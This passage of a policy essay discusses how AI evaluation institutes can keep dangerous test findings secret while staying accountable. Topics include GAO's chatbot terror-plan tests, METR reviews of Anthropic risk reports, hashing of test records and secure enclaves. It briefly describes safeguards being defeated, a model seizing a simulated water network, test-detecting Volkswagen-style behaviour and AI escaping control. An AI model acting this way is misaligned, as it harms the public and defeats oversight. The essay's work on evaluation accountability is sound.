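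GAO withheld its prompts and its methods for defeating the safeguards, which is easy to defend. It also called the systems Platforms A to D in its detailed findings, so readers can't match a company to a plan. It had good reason to do this. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. The platforms had also faced different tasks, so linking each result to a company would have invited an unfair ranking. GAO did name all four companies and report that all four systems had failed, so no company could use the anonymity to deny having a problem.

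The missing details made GAO's findings harder to check. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what investigators had added, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Only someone with the transcripts could settle that. OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused more often, but this was the company's own check on a different model. Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO did discuss more than 300 of its prompts with one company.

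GAO still has to answer to Congress for its work, unlike an institute that publishes on its own initiative. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the tests, and GAO is sending copies to several congressional committees. Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and has promised an early hearing on AI risks, where members could ask GAO what it withheld.

### Different versions for different readers

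An institute can also write several versions of one report. ISED's post distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as other governments and independent overseers, and the developer. Legislators with security clearance could receive a further version, much as American senators asked in August for an unclassified answer about the halted reports with a classified annex. For the water company test, the versions might look like this:

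| Reader | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Transcripts and a description of the attack | At once |
| The remote-access program's maker | The flaw and how to reproduce it | At once |
| Vetted outside experts | Transcripts, read on the institute's premises | Within weeks |
| Legislators with clearance | An annex naming the program and the water companies that use it | When ministers receive the warning |
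| The public | The score, method and limits, then details of the flaw | On the model's release, then after the repair |

The experts would have a good chance of finding the password, because they could follow each attack from beginning to end. The legislators probably wouldn't find it, but they could ask ministers whether anyone had warned the water companies, and could use a budget or a public hearing to put pressure on the institute. Tiered reports work much better if the experts, who have no such power, report to the legislators as well as to the institute.

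Delayed release needs a deadline. If the institute promises only that it will publish results "when it is safe", it can easily end up never publishing them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a program's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An institute could set a similar limit and be required to justify any extension in writing to a committee.

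Different versions of a report can also leave readers with different impressions, even if every sentence is true. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. An institute could likewise report in its summary that a model "did not reach" a threshold of three successes without adding that it had succeeded twice.

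Legislators who read a classified annex may also be unable to tell the public what is wrong. In 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the US government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, a counter-terrorism law, but secrecy rules prevented them from describing it. Most Americans learned what the senators had meant only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of phone records. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which reads classified material about the intelligence agencies, must state in its reports to Parliament whether it has left anything out at the prime minister's insistence. This is a partial remedy, because the public learns that something is missing but not whether it matters.

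### Reviewers who read the unredacted report

An outside reviewer can read the full report, compare it with the public one, and tell the public whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's conclusions. The clearest examples come from a company, Anthropic, which has let METR read non-public versions of its risk reports. METR's *Updates* page lists five resulting reviews between October 2025 and November 2026.

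For the first, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts, asked for further evidence, and concluded that the redactions were "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly. The second was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which found the evidence generally clearly represented but suggested further analysis in some places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The questions are important because a company can also leave evidence out of both the public and unredacted versions, and a reviewer who looked only at the redacted passages would not know it existed.

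METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which gave readers of the company's risk report a second opinion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The value of such a review depends on what the reviewer may publish. In the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw without the public finding out, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's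 Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but said that it had removed nothing and that they had not changed their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers might never have heard of one that Anthropic had vetoed.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's assessments under newer terms announced in October. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can describe in general terms what it removed and say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators, including the biosafety group SecureBio, have less access and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A government could offer an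 outside reviewer similar terms, with a fixed list of removable information that included working attack code and intelligence sources but not embarrassing results.

Even a candid reviewer may leave the public with little evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a project separate from the new arrangement, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

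Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would make the risks worse. That argument is reasonable if rapid development is itself the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how many of them safety alone would have required.

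Reviewers also need independence, time and good security. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic requires evaluators to have no shares in the company and no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR still needs the company's goodwill to keep its access, as UK AISI does. Reviewers may also lack time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their effort keeping up with the company's documents. A government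 institute produces far fewer documents than a developer, so six reviewers might be enough for it. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which they probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

In the water company test, a reviewer who compared the two versions of the report would find nothing wrong, because the institute hasn't noticed the password and neither version mentions it. A reviewer with the transcripts could find the password and announce that a fault had weakened the result, without naming the flaw in the program. The institute would find that statement hard to ignore, but the reviewer could not force it to repeat the test.

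Someone also has to order a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The article also reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, had reviewed an incident that the company redacted from the public version. A developer's own model is not an independent reviewer. If an institute could likewise choose when it was reviewed and by whom, it could avoid a review of its weakest work.

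### Proving that nobody has changed a record

An institute can use a cryptographic hash to prove later that it has not altered a record, without showing the record to anyone now. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if an institute publishes a file's hash, anyone who later receives the file can check that it has not changed.

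An institute could use this in three steps:

1. Before the test, it writes down the tasks, settings and warning threshold in one file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash with the date.
2. After the test, it does the same with a second file containing the scores and all the transcripts.
3. On a date fixed in advance, it gives both files to an overseer, who hashes them again and compares the results with the published strings.

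The random number stops outsiders from guessing what is in a file. If the second file contained only the number of successes in ten attempts, there would be eleven possible files, from zero successes to ten. Anyone could hash all eleven and see which one matched. Adding a long random number creates far too many possible files to try.

This takes almost no extra work. UK AISI already writes much of its report before it starts testing, and a computer can hash a long document in under a second. In the water company test, the institute could not secretly raise its threshold from three successes to five to avoid an awkward warning, or delete the transcript of a successful attack, because the files would no longer match their hashes.

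A matching hash does not show that the record is true. If the institute had invented all ten results before hashing them, the hashes would still match. A problem like the password is more likely. The password was in the transcripts from the beginning, so an overseer who only compared hashes would confirm that the record was unchanged without learning that it was misleading.

A dishonest institute could also get round the method by running the test twice and publishing a hash only for the run it preferred, or by publishing hashes for two different thresholds and later revealing only the more convenient one. A public register with one numbered entry for each test would make this harder, especially if the overseer compared it with the developer's logs of how often the institute used the model. The institute could also lose the files or refuse to hand them over. The hash would still show the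 public that a record had existed, but the power to demand that record has to come from a law or a written agreement that names the overseer and the date for handing it over.

Hashing each part of the record separately would let the institute show everyone the file with the threshold, but show the transcripts only to people with clearance. Everyone could then check that the threshold had not changed, although they would still depend on the cleared readers to confirm the score.

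### Testing without revealing the model or the questions

A hash can protect a finished record, but secrecy causes difficulties during a test too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. The developer and the evaluator each have a private set, which contains what they want to hide from the other, and a required set, which contains what they need from the other. A "mutual privacy problem" exists if both of these statements are true:

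developer's private set ∩ evaluator's required set ≠ ∅

evaluator's private set ∩ developer's required set ≠ ∅

The symbols mean that the two sets overlap. For instance, an institute may need to see a model's internal activity, which the developer wants to hide. The developer may want to watch the institute's work to check that it stays within agreed limits, but would then see the secret questions.

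In most outside evaluations, the evaluator sends questions to servers that the developer runs and has to trust the developer not to keep the questions. Some developers offer not to retain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether this covers evaluations or whether an outsider could verify it. They compare the risk with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the engine behaved. A developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

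A secure enclave could protect both the developer's model and the institute's questions. It is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer sends in the encrypted model, the institute sends in the encrypted questions, and only the results they have agreed to release come out. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program it ran. The developer and the institute then need less trust in each other, but both have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

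A 2024 pilot by Trask and colleagues showed that this can work on a small scale. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the pilot could run only benchmarks, and the evaluator could see the model's architecture, though not its weights. Revealing the architecture is a serious limitation because developers often treat it as a trade secret. The water company test would be much harder to run this way than a list of questions, because the enclave would have to run a whole simulated network and an agent working in it for hours.

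A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could first publish a commitment to its model's weights, similar to a hash, and then prove that a model with those weights had produced a certain score. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. But the existing proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examined assume that the developer can see the whole test, so they protect the developer's secrets but not the institute's.

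These proofs also take a lot of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could produce a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. But a hacking agent may call a much larger model thousands of times in one attempt, and an institute may need ten attempts at each task.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer had done the calculation correctly. The model did take control of the pumps four times, so a proof of that score would be valid despite the password. An enclave that released only the score could make the fault harder to find than in an ordinary test, because the teams in the joint exercises found most of their faults by reading transcripts. An institute that used an enclave would therefore need to let at least some reviewers read what the model had done inside it.

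The most practical use of these methods may be to identify model versions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. In the longer term, cryptography might prove that the version on sale is the one that evaluators tested. Readers of British and American reports often can't tell whether the two match, and such a proof would settle this without revealing any test questions.

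Bucknall and colleagues also discuss using a neutral intermediary, which needs no new technology. The intermediary would see the model and the questions, run the test, and tell each side only what it is entitled to know. Developers would have to give up some control over the process, and everyone would have to trust the intermediary.

### Who can judge the overseer

When evidence stays secret, the public has to take the word of a legislator, reviewer or intermediary about it. That overseer may miss a problem because they lack expertise, or find it and keep quiet because they lack independence. A government could then claim that an institute was accountable when nobody was checking its work properly.

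Cotra (2026) extends this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A financial auditor can check a company's books against established accounting rules, but an AI reviewer often has no such rules and must form an opinion, which other experts can't test unless they see the evidence.

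The work on Anthropic's pace of development supports her. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR's staff also disagreed somewhat among themselves. Since even experts with unusually good access were this uncertain, a different team might well have reached another conclusion from the same evidence, but no other team can try because of the redactions.

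The best reply is to divide the overseer's work according to the expertise it needs. An ordinary auditor with the logs and the published hashes could check, without knowing much about AI, whether the institute followed its written protocol, reported every run or changed the threshold. Those checks would rule out some of the most serious kinds of dishonesty. The remaining questions, such as whether a simulated water company is realistic, require experts. A legislature could appoint two or more experts through different parties or committees and let them publish separate opinions, so that the public would at least see where they disagreed.

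The GAO report shows that an overseer working for legislators can still get technical help. GAO's investigators asked outside experts whether the attack plans were viable, and they didn't need the developers' permission to run the tests. FedScoop notes that GAO more often reviews the government's work, so examining the American centre's evaluations would be closer to its usual job than testing chatbots. GAO could not study an unreleased model by signing up as an ordinary customer, but it could ask for the centre's records.

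Delayed release also lets outsiders judge the reviewers. Once the maker of the remote-access program has fixed the flaw, the institute can publish most of the transcripts from the water company test. Outside experts could then find the password. If a reviewer had called the test sound, the public would know that the reviewer was wrong and could give less weight to that person's next statement. Reviewers who expect this have good reason to read carefully. The hashes would show that the institute had not edited the transcripts before releasing them.

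This answers much of the objection for cyber findings, which usually need to stay secret only for a limited time. It works far less well for biology, where the institute might never be able to release the evidence. The public would have to judge the overseers of biology tests by their record on other cases.
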